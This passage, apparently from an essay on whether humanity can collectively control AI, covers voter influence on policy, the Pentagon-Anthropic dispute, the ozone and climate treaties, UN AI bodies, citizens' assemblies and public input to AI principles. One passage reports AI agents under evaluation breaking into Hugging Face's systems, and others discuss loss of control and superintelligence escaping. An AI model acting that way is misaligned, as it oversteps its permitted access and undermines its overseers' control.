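| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that the apparent influence of average citizens almost vanishes once other groups' preferences are taken into account. They concluded that ordinary Americans often get what they want, but mostly because richer people want it too. Even when four-fifths of the rich supported a proposed change, the government adopted it only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent when one-fifth did.

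Critics have questioned how much these numbers show. The preferences of the two income groups were highly correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the method can greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same questions and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of them. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent.

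This makes the rich look much less dominant, although counting majorities treats a narrow disagreement the same as a large one. The model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in whether policies passed. And a household needed only about $146,000 a year to reach the 90th percentile in 2012, the level used to represent "elites", so the data provide little evidence about the influence of someone who owns an AI company.

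Research that compares countries is somewhat more encouraging. *The opinion-policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, 2019) examined 20 specific issues in 31 European democracies. It found that policy was strongly related to public opinion, with little sign that electoral systems or the division of powers affected this relationship. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) compared policy with the preferences of different income groups across countries and found that it matched those of the rich slightly better. Wealthier people seem to have an advantage in many democracies, but not one so large that governments ignore everyone else.

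None of these correlations can establish who has control. Control in Ingham's sense depends on what the government would do if a majority wanted something else, which a record of actual preferences cannot directly show. If the middle class happens to agree with the rich, it may get the policies it wants without having any control. Politicians can also influence their supporters' views, as Gore did.

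A lack of correlation can be equally misleading. Suppose a government always anticipates how much voters want it to spend on schools and spends exactly that. Whatever happened to the budget, people would say in surveys that they wanted no change. A researcher would therefore find no link between demands for change and actual changes, even though the voters could be firmly in control.

A better test is to change how much power people have and see whether policy changes. Brazil came close to running such an experiment in 1998, when municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used electronic voting machines while most smaller ones kept paper ballots. Voters who read poorly had often filled in the paper ballots incorrectly, so their votes did not count. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), Thomas Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and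 below the threshold and found that the machines led to many more valid votes. He then estimated the effect on policy by comparing states that had adopted the machines at different paces. State governments moved spending towards health care, and less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies.

The machines presumably did not change what poorer Brazilians wanted from their governments, so this is good evidence that votes can affect policy. It supports the view that voters control broad priorities more than it supports the view that they control particular decisions. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI policy, and officials probably have more discretion over a technical subject that voters seldom consider.

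### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a state and a company fought over who could decide how the military used Claude. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems.

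Anthropic challenged the designation, and on 27 August a federal court in California ruled that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a different law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

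The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic sees that ability as part of what makes Claude controllable, since it lets the company correct the model or limit its use. The military had reason to see it as a threat, because a supplier might change a system that soldiers depended on. Requiring that an AI system stay "under human control" does not resolve this dispute, because humans on both sides wanted to control it for different purposes.

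Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude without conditions, and the Pentagon could refuse to buy it with them, so each could prevent what the other wanted. But the state had more alternatives. If another company's model was good enough, the military could get AI without Anthropic's restrictions, and Anthropic could not stop that company from supplying it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had some control over the goal of keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, but much less over the goal of keeping any AI out of them.

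The American state could still be a single agent even though its courts appeared to disagree. The two rulings applied different laws, so both could be right. The state can also settle real conflicts between its courts, because litigants can appeal and a higher court's decision binds the lower ones. Pettit's account of group agents requires this sort of ability to notice and repair contradictions.

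The procedure still left out most of the people its outcome could affect. American voters had elected the president whose administration made the designation, but they did not vote on the restrictions. Anthropic's conditions on surveillance would have protected Americans, and the US military would presumably use autonomous weapons mostly abroad. People in other countries had no vote in the American government or in Anthropic and were not parties to the case.

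### When control by some people counts as control by humanity

A company or a state can hold control over AI, and if humans run it, some humans hold that control too. Humanity as a whole would hold it only if people in general could set the company's or state's goals, or at least reverse its decisions. Having humans in charge is not enough, just as a plane's passengers do not control it merely because the pilot is also human.

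The two AI companies fail this test, even though they probably take humanity's interests more seriously than most companies do. Their stated purposes mention everyone, which affects what their directors should consider, but people in general cannot choose or dismiss those directors. The translator in Lagos who lost her work to an American model could buy a Class A share in Anthropic after its stock market listing. But she and all the other ordinary shareholders would together have 49.9 per cent of the vote, which is not enough to win unless the founders were deadlocked.

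Democratic states come closer. Their citizens have some control over them, as the Brazilian evidence suggests, and a state can regulate companies that ignore everyone else. But each state answers at most to its own people. The United States and China, which lead in AI, together contain only about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. If their governments decided how the world would develop superintelligence, most people would have no part in the decision, even if it turned out well for them.

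A state would hold control on humanity's behalf only if people abroad had some means of making it respond, either through their own governments or through a body that several states had agreed to obey. Doing what people everywhere want would not be enough, because getting what one wants is not sufficient for control, just as it is not sufficient for joint authorship.

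## International agreements as decisions by humanity

States can agree to obey a common rule, and people often describe the most successful of these agreements as decisions by humanity. Chin and colleagues treat the rescue of the ozone layer as a working control loop for the whole species, in which humanity sensed that the layer was thinning, collectively decided to ban the chemicals responsible, and intervened by carrying out the bans. But particular people took each of these steps, and most of humanity took part in none of them.

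One can find out who held control in such a case by asking who set the goal, what rule made the decision binding, who could refuse or leave, and whether anyone could revise the goal later. The answers are quite different for the ozone treaty, the campaign against smallpox and the climate agreements.

### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Many American shoppers stopped buying CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978, before anyone had observed a serious loss of ozone.

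In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded similarly low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors. Humanity's detection of the loss therefore depended on a few people who trusted the readings from a ground instrument.

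Governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the discovery, but it committed them only to research and cooperation. They spent the next two years negotiating limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted deep cuts, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, preferred to cap production capacity. The American government estimated that the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers that the country would gain even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it had a good chance of selling the substitutes.

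Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed a compromise, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the ozone loss over Antarctica. It required each party to halve its use of the main CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the century, in two steps. The parties could cancel the second step only by a two-thirds majority that also represented at least two-thirds of their total consumption.

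The parties can also tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, without negotiating a new one. They must first try to reach consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those voting can decide. The treaty article reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes such decisions binding on all parties, normally six months after formal notification. A country can therefore vote against a stricter limit and still have to obey it. This is rare in international law, where states usually have to accept a new obligation before it binds them.

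At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption, which gave the biggest users of CFCs extra weight. An amendment published by the UN Environment Programme replaced this condition with two majorities, one among the developing countries that receive special terms and one among all the others, so neither group can outvote the other. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged countries from holding out.

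The parties to the Montreal Protocol have often used its adjustment procedure. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from their second meeting, in 1990, and from later meetings in Copenhagen, Vienna and Montreal. In 1990 they replaced the plan to halve CFC use with one to end it by 2000. Two years later, in adjustments that the *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes as binding on all parties, they changed the deadline for richer countries from 2000 to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The sixth edition of UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* collects every decision the parties had taken by the end of 2002.

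The Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it costly for countries not to join. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits. As more countries joined, those that refused had a smaller market for these goods.

China and India stayed out at first, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should help pay for the remedy. In 1990 the parties set up a fund through which richer countries cover the extra cost of replacing the chemicals in poorer ones. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, which has received more than $4 billion. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

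Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled chemicals. CFCs last for decades in the air, so chlorine from the controlled chemicals in the lower atmosphere fell by only about a tenth between its 1993 peak and 2020. In the international scientific assessment of 2022, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2066 over the Antarctic.

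The loop has also caught a serious violation. In 2018 a team led by the American government scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

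### Smallpox

The World Health Assembly, in which each member state of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote, adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, a year after the Soviet Union proposed it. The effort received little money until 1967, when the WHO began a more intensive campaign. Smallpox was then infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The Soviet Union and the United States both gave substantial help despite the Cold War. Health workers learned that they did not have to vaccinate everyone if they found each outbreak quickly and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

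The Assembly's resolution did not legally oblige any government to cooperate, so the WHO had to persuade each one to admit its staff and look for cases. But in South Asia, some vaccinators broke into houses and vaccinated people by force. These people were part of the humanity that was supposedly acting, yet they had little control over whether they were vaccinated.

The WHO could change its methods as it learned, and the Assembly could have abandoned the goal, as it did with malaria. Being able to revise the decision matters less here than for a problem that keeps changing, because success was meant to be permanent. The Assembly has still had to decide what to do with the smallpox samples kept in the United States and Russia, and has repeatedly put off destroying them.

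### Kyoto and Paris

Chin and colleagues also cite the 1997 Kyoto Protocol as a case in which a large proportion of humanity agreed on a goal. The protocol required industrialised countries to cut their average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012 to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. Developing countries had no such targets. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 per cent penalty.

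The penalty had little force, because countries could stay out, withdraw, or decline a target for the next period. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against accepting any treaty that exempted developing countries in this way, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada withdrew in 2012, when it was far from meeting its target. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second period came into force on the last day of that period.

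The Paris Agreement of 2015 dealt with the problem of countries refusing to take part by requiring less of them. Its parties share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country decides how much it will contribute. Each must submit a new pledge every five years but has no legal duty to achieve it. The parties to the underlying climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they make nearly all important decisions by consensus. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

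Emissions have kept rising. Burning fossil fuels and making cement released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and, the Global Carbon Project estimates, about 38 billion in 2025. UNEP estimates that total greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were equivalent to 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. In late 2025 UNEP expected existing policies to lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries kept their latest pledges. Forecasts were above 3°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, so the agreement may well have helped, as has cheap solar power. But governments are not on course to reach the goal they announced for the whole world.

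| | Ozone | Smallpox | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | A few dozen governments, later all | Member states of the WHO | Governments, with targets only for industrialised countries | Nearly all governments together, but each sets its own contribution |
| What made it binding? | A treaty, trade restrictions and majority votes on stricter limits | Nothing in law; persuasion and aid | A treaty with a weak penalty | A duty to submit pledges, but not to fulfil them |
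| Who could refuse or leave? | Any state, at a growing cost | Any state, but not always individuals | Any state, at little cost | Any state, at little cost |
| Could anyone revise the goal? | Yes, even against a minority's wishes | Yes, by a vote of the Assembly | Only for states that accepted new targets | Yes, by consensus; each state revises its own pledge |

### One agent, many states or a few leaders

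The parties to the Montreal Protocol come close to being a group agent. Unlike the strangers in Pettit's human chain, they have regular meetings, scientific advisers, a budget and a rule for changing their goal, so they had a way to respond when new measurements showed that halving CFC use would not be enough. Their agency is narrow, like a chess club's, and doesn't extend to matters such as border disputes. The members of this agent are states, so it is an agent of governments rather than of humanity.

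A simpler explanation is that the governments' interests happened to align. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the treaty largely codified early cuts in CFCs that many countries were ready to make anyway. The American estimate that acting alone would pay fits this view. If it is right, the 1987 agreement shows little about whether states can decide together against their separate interests.

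This explanation fits later events less well. China and India did not find it worthwhile to join until other countries had restricted trade and offered money. In the five-country example, a country that broke a joint decision gained a lot. The ozone treaty worked partly because its parties changed such incentives, which states could hardly have done alone.

Leadership by a few countries also explains much of this cooperation. The United States had the largest CFC industry and pushed for cuts, and members of its Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that did not join. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly important in the smallpox campaign. But a country that needs others to join doesn't have full control. American negotiators had to accept weaker CFC cuts in 1987 than they wanted, and richer countries had to pay before the largest developing countries would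 join.

These explanations are compatible. A few governments led, others found that their interests agreed or could be made to agree, and together they built a body that could revise its own decisions. Ordinary people played some part. American shoppers who gave up spray cans and voters who wanted action may count as joint authors, in Lovett and Zuehl's sense, if their pressure helped cause the result. But most people in 1987 had never heard of the negotiations, and many lived under governments they could not remove.

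### The cases people remember

The argument from ozone and smallpox that humanity can control its future has a selection problem, because those cases were chosen for their success. If states attempted a hundred such projects and two succeeded by luck, people would still remember those two and could write convincing histories of why they worked. Other eradication efforts have gone less well. In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria, but gave up on it in 1969. In 1988 governments resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, but missed that date.

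A fairer test would start with attempts chosen without regard to their outcomes. Steven Hoffman and colleagues came closer to this in 2022, when they reviewed 224 studies of the effects of treaties. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. This fits the contrast between Montreal's trade restrictions and Kyoto's weak penalty, though researchers do not choose which treaties to study at random either.

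Selection can also hide successes, because nobody observes an arms race that an agreement prevented. A failure of cooperation that killed everybody would bias the record in the opposite direction, because no one would be left to write about it.

The successful efforts to phase out CFCs and eradicate smallpox also had unusual advantages. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Smallpox had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave long protection. Climate change is harder to address because nearly every part of the economy depends on fossil fuels. Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that few companies build it, but it is their main business, and no harmless substitute offers the same commercial and military advantages.

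### AI at the United Nations

Governments have so far created two UN bodies for AI, one to assess the evidence and one to discuss it. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days whose co-chairs write a summary. Neither body may cover military AI.

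The General Assembly adopted this resolution without a vote in August 2025, but when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative appealed to sovereignty and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The defeat had little effect on the United States, because the panel has no power over American companies.

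The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, but finds little agreement on principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Participants said very little about which forum could stop AI development from threatening peace or security. They came closest to agreement on access to the technology for everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described what "any future agreement" should be like, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

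The sensing part of the loop works better. A few days before the Dialogue, the panel published a preliminary report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, as saying that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. In September the panel examined a summer incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel reported that stopping this incident gave no assurance that humans could reliably control AI agents. It also suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders.

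Governments are paying attention to AI. In that month's general debate at the UN, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke addressed it, up from five in the debate four years earlier, according to the Assembly's president in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But on 25 November a divided UN committee approved, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's role in discussing the non-military use of AI for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Ireland, speaking for the European Union, accused the draft of trying to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

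In these votes, states decide by majority rule, and humanity as a whole has no such rule. Each state has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India. The General Assembly has set a goal of discussing AI, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and any state can ignore the results of the discussion without having to withdraw from an agreement. The Assembly can also easily revise the arrangement, and may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue in a review during the session that begins in September 2027.

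No treaty in force limits how capable an AI system may become. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries began signing in 2024, legally binds the countries that ratify it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it excludes national defence. Governments have not set any common goal for the development of superintelligence that anyone could enforce, refuse or revise.

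One could compare this with ozone in 1985, when governments had agreed only to study the problem. They agreed on cuts two years later. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, might start a similar process, since its co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI. But the country with the largest CFC industry led the campaign to limit CFCs, while the United States, which has the leading AI companies, objects even to a panel that gives no instructions.

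Governments may also have less time to act on AI than they had on ozone. Chin and colleagues think the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage, because humanity should set its goals carefully. But the UN panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Slow deliberation is a good way to choose a goal if the choice stays open in the meantime. The ozone negotiators could safely begin with a cut that was too small because they were able to tighten it three years later. Governments might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped their control.

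Barnett and Abeyta have drafted the kind of treaty that is missing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, with inspections because neither trusts the other. According to the *Summary* (2026) from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures against outsiders would begin with steps such as sanctions and, if nothing else worked, extend to narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The coalition would thus try to make refusal impossible, whereas the ozone treaty only made it expensive. If the new treaty worked, the coalition's members would control whether anyone built a superintelligence, and countries outside it would have to live with a decision they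 had no part in making.

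## Mass votes, global assemblies and surveys

If a few governments restricted superintelligence by treaty, most people would have no part in the decision. Several projects have tried to let large numbers of people decide or speak without going through their governments. Judging what these projects achieved requires asking separately whether people had similar opinions, whether they reached a common decision, and whether they had the power to carry it out.

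### Crowds that played chess

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player, accepted a similar challenge on Chess.com.

| | Kasparov against the World | Carlsen against the World |
|---|---|---|
| Players | More than 50,000, from over 75 countries | More than 143,000 |
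| Voting rule | The move with the most votes | The move with the most votes |
| Time for each vote | 18 hours | 24 hours |
| Advisers | Four young players | Five coaches |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in just over six weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | Draw |

Microsoft, which hosted the 1999 match, had feared it would be one-sided, because another champion had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters three years earlier. It recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves. One of them, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, became central to the World Team's work. She collected ideas and objections from the online forum in a single tree of analysis, so people could see the case for a move without repeating one another's work. Even much stronger players began sending her suggestions. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the voters always chose the move she recommended,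 sometimes when the other three advisers all preferred a different one.

These crowds behaved much like agents. They had a fixed goal and faced one decision at a time, and the host made each vote binding by playing the move that won the vote. Jørgensen and colleagues' test supports this, because someone who treated the World Team as a single strong player trying to win would have predicted its moves fairly well.

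The voters did not need similar opinions to do this. In the closest vote of 1999, the winning move got 42.61 per cent and the runner-up 42.14 per cent. Another move won with only 35 per cent. Voters who had wanted a different move then had to play on from the resulting position. Under this rule, a move could also have won even if most voters preferred a particular alternative. On the 36th move, two proposals got just over 37 per cent each and the rest of the votes went to other moves, so a run-off might have reversed the result.

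Voting on each move separately does not give a team a plan, and Krush's analysis did much to supply one. Her influence raises Pettit's worry about groups that depend on a single spokesperson. On the 54th move the voters followed her into the mistake that lost the game, although another adviser had recommended a move that would have kept it level. But she was more like an influential committee chair than a dictator, because much of her advice came from the forum and the voters had overruled her on the 51st move.

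Carlsen's opponents depended less on their advisers. Chess.com's *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match* (2025) had predicted that he would "almost definitely" win, because he was the best player in the world. Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, had beaten nearly 70,000 people in a similar match the year before. On the fifth move the crowd almost gave away a piece. *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS, reports that 35 per cent voted for the blunder, only 700 votes fewer than for the move that was chosen. One of the coaches, who writes as Fischwitsch, recalls in *Magnus Vs. The World Update* that the blunder led the early voting until discussion among the players turned people against it.

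On the twelfth move the crowd pushed a pawn against the urgent advice of the coaches, who thought it a serious mistake. Carlsen was pleased to see it at first, but later realised that it was a good move. After that, the coaches and the more active players agreed on replies to Carlsen's likely moves before he made them, so that sound replies would collect votes early. The crowd already had a voting rule, but it had to organise itself further to play well.

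Most people who joined took little part. The players cast 508,000 votes in total, about 16,000 a move, so only about one in nine voted on a typical move.

Microsoft, which hosted the game, also kept control over which options the World Team could vote on and which votes counted. When the team was losing in 1999, some disgruntled players proposed a deliberate blunder. It won the vote, but Microsoft threw out the result because of ballot-stuffing. Voters could resign only after Microsoft added that option, which 51 per cent eventually chose.

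Everyone who joined wanted to play chess, could see the whole board and had agreed to the rules by taking part. The 143,000 people who played Carlsen were only about one in 56,000 people alive, and nobody had chosen them to represent the rest.

### A hundred people chosen by lottery

The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis wanted a group that resembled humanity, which a group of volunteers does not. Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly* describes their two lotteries. They first drew 100 points on the globe, with more densely populated places more likely to be chosen. Local organisations near each point then found possible members, mostly by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street. The organisers held the second lottery among the resulting 675 candidates, drawing 100 people who matched the world's population in age, gender, geography, education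 and attitude to climate change.

Each member thus stood for about 80 million people. With a sample this small, even a perfect lottery could easily have produced an assembly in which only 40 members, or as many as 60, supported a view held by half of humanity.

The members met online for 68 hours over eleven weeks to discuss how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively. A committee of experts set this question, wrote the information booklet and chose the speakers. The members agreed on Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021), which calls on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, protect nature in law, and add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

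It is hard to know how much this agreement reveals about humanity's opinions. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the project in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using interviews, surveys and observation, and found that people from diverse backgrounds had not expressed very diverse views. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth or the reality of climate change, although the organisers had tried to include people with different attitudes to the climate. Many members saw the assembly as a class and the facilitators as their teachers, and they had little chance to question the experts, whose talks were recorded. Informed people anywhere might reach the same agreement, or it may largely reflect what these experts taught the members.

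Members also took part on very unequal terms. Almost two-thirds needed a translator, and some dealt with power cuts or a curfew. One woman in South America travelled twelve kilometres by motorbike to reach a translator and an internet connection, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Curato and colleagues deliberately focused their interviews on disadvantaged members, so the average member probably had an easier time. But the researchers also note that 85 per cent of the members came from the developing world, while 60 per cent of the central organising group came from richer countries.

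The assembly had no power to carry out its decisions. No government had commissioned it, and the organisers had no agreed channel for passing its conclusions to decision-makers. The members presented an interim text at the UN climate conference COP26 on 1 November and approved the final version on 18 December, about five weeks after the conference ended. The UN Secretary-General endorsed the project, but the organisers accepted that its influence on the conference was limited.

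The decision was also not clearly humanity's. The members wrote in their declaration that the lottery had selected them "to represent the interests of the citizens", but the organisers wrote in their glossary that members represented only themselves. The organisers are right by Hobbes's standard, because nobody outside the assembly had authorised its members to speak for them. With a larger sample, one could perhaps predict quite accurately what everyone would think after the same discussions, but people outside the sample would still not have taken part in those discussions or agreed to accept the result.

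A second assembly, on food and climate, met between January and March 2026. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*, it had 105 members from more than 60 countries, so most countries still had no member. They talked for 42 hours and produced 22 recommendations. This time the organisers had worked with the Brazilian government, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate conference, to create a "Citizens' Track" for public participation. But the assembly began about two months after the conference ended. In January one of the organisers wrote in DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) that discussions on AI would follow later in the year.

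Davies, Field Reid and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), published in July to coincide with the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), they want a "docking point" that would link community assemblies to international negotiations and let information flow both ways. This would provide the channel that was missing in 2021. However, governments do not make binding decisions at the UN Dialogue, so citizens who gained access to it would be heard but would have little power.

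### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI companies can put people's opinions into practice much faster than the UN can, if they choose to. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input to technology, asked about 1,000 American adults which principles an AI model should follow. Anthropic trains its models on a list of principles it calls a constitution, and its staff had written the existing one. The participants roughly matched the US adult population in age, gender, income and region. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

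Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers kept statements that had broad support in both groups, merged similar ones, and reworded them as training instructions. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's principles and one on its own constitution. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in the nine areas the researchers tested.

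This is good evidence that a company can train a working model on principles from the public. But participants only voted on individual statements. The researchers chose the threshold for agreement and wrote the final list, so the participants did not make the decision. The method also left some of the hardest questions unresolved. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, so the list included neither position. A model may still have to favour one of them when a user asks for help with something that benefits the user and harms others.

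Only Anthropic could decide which of the trial's principles to use, if any. The two models were only for research, but when Anthropic trained its Claude 3 models, it added one of the principles, which encourages respect for disability rights.

The Collective Intelligence Project has since expanded beyond the United States with its Global Dialogues, which are separate from the UN's Dialogue of the same name. In each round, around a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and react to one another's answers. In rounds held in 2025, participants tended to trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. The Project publishes the data for developers and governments, but they have no obligation to act on it. The more than two billion people without internet access cannot take part.

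### How far opinions about AI converge

Opinion polls require even less of people, since respondents need not discuss anything or agree on a text. Most American adults, including majorities of both main parties, think AI is developing too fast, and few think it is developing too slowly.

The agreement may not extend to what anyone should do. One person may think AI is developing too fast because it threatens jobs, and want better unemployment benefits. Another may fear it will escape human control and want to close the laboratories. A third may want the government to stay out and hope companies slow down by themselves. All three would give a pollster the same answer, but no single policy could satisfy them all.

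*Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If this pattern held throughout Asia and Latin America, which contain about two-thirds of humanity, a worldwide vote might well go against what most Americans want. The survey alone is not enough to show this, because it covered only about a sixth of the world's countries, and someone can be excited about AI and still want it to develop more slowly.

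Americans who want slower development can pressure a government that has authority over several of the leading laboratories. A Brazilian or Indonesian who holds the same opinion has no comparable way to act on it. Similar opinions in many countries would therefore not give people similar control.

### From many preferences to one will

A more ambitious proposal is to measure what everyone wants and have AI pursue it. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue that the most powerful institutions and AI systems should aim at the "will of humanity", because humanity should be able to choose its own future and giving powerful systems any other aim would risk taking that choice away.

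They borrow their idea of a will from Hobbes, who defined it as the last desire or aversion before a person acts. They extend this to all the considered preferences about possible futures that determine what someone would voluntarily do. The will of humanity is then the set of everyone's individual wills.

To make this usable, they imagine a table called a Will matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each item. An item can be almost anything that describes a possible future, such as a sentence about global temperature or a video of a new city. The entry *wᵢⱼ* records how well item *j* fits the will of person *i*. If *mⱼₖ* measures how well item *j* describes a possible future *k*, then that future fits person *i*'s will to the degree

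Σⱼ *wᵢⱼ mⱼₖ*

An ideal government or AI system would predict the results of each available action and choose the one whose results best fit the will of humanity. This requires a further function, which Konya and colleagues call φ. It takes a possible future and information about everyone's will, and produces a single number for how well they match.

The difficulty of collective choice lies in φ. Suppose humanity consisted of Amara, Bruno and Chen from the board described earlier, and the matrix contained these scores out of ten for three futures.

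| | Halt AI development | Slow it down | Speed it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Bruno | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Chen | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total score | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| First choices | 1 | 0 | 2 |

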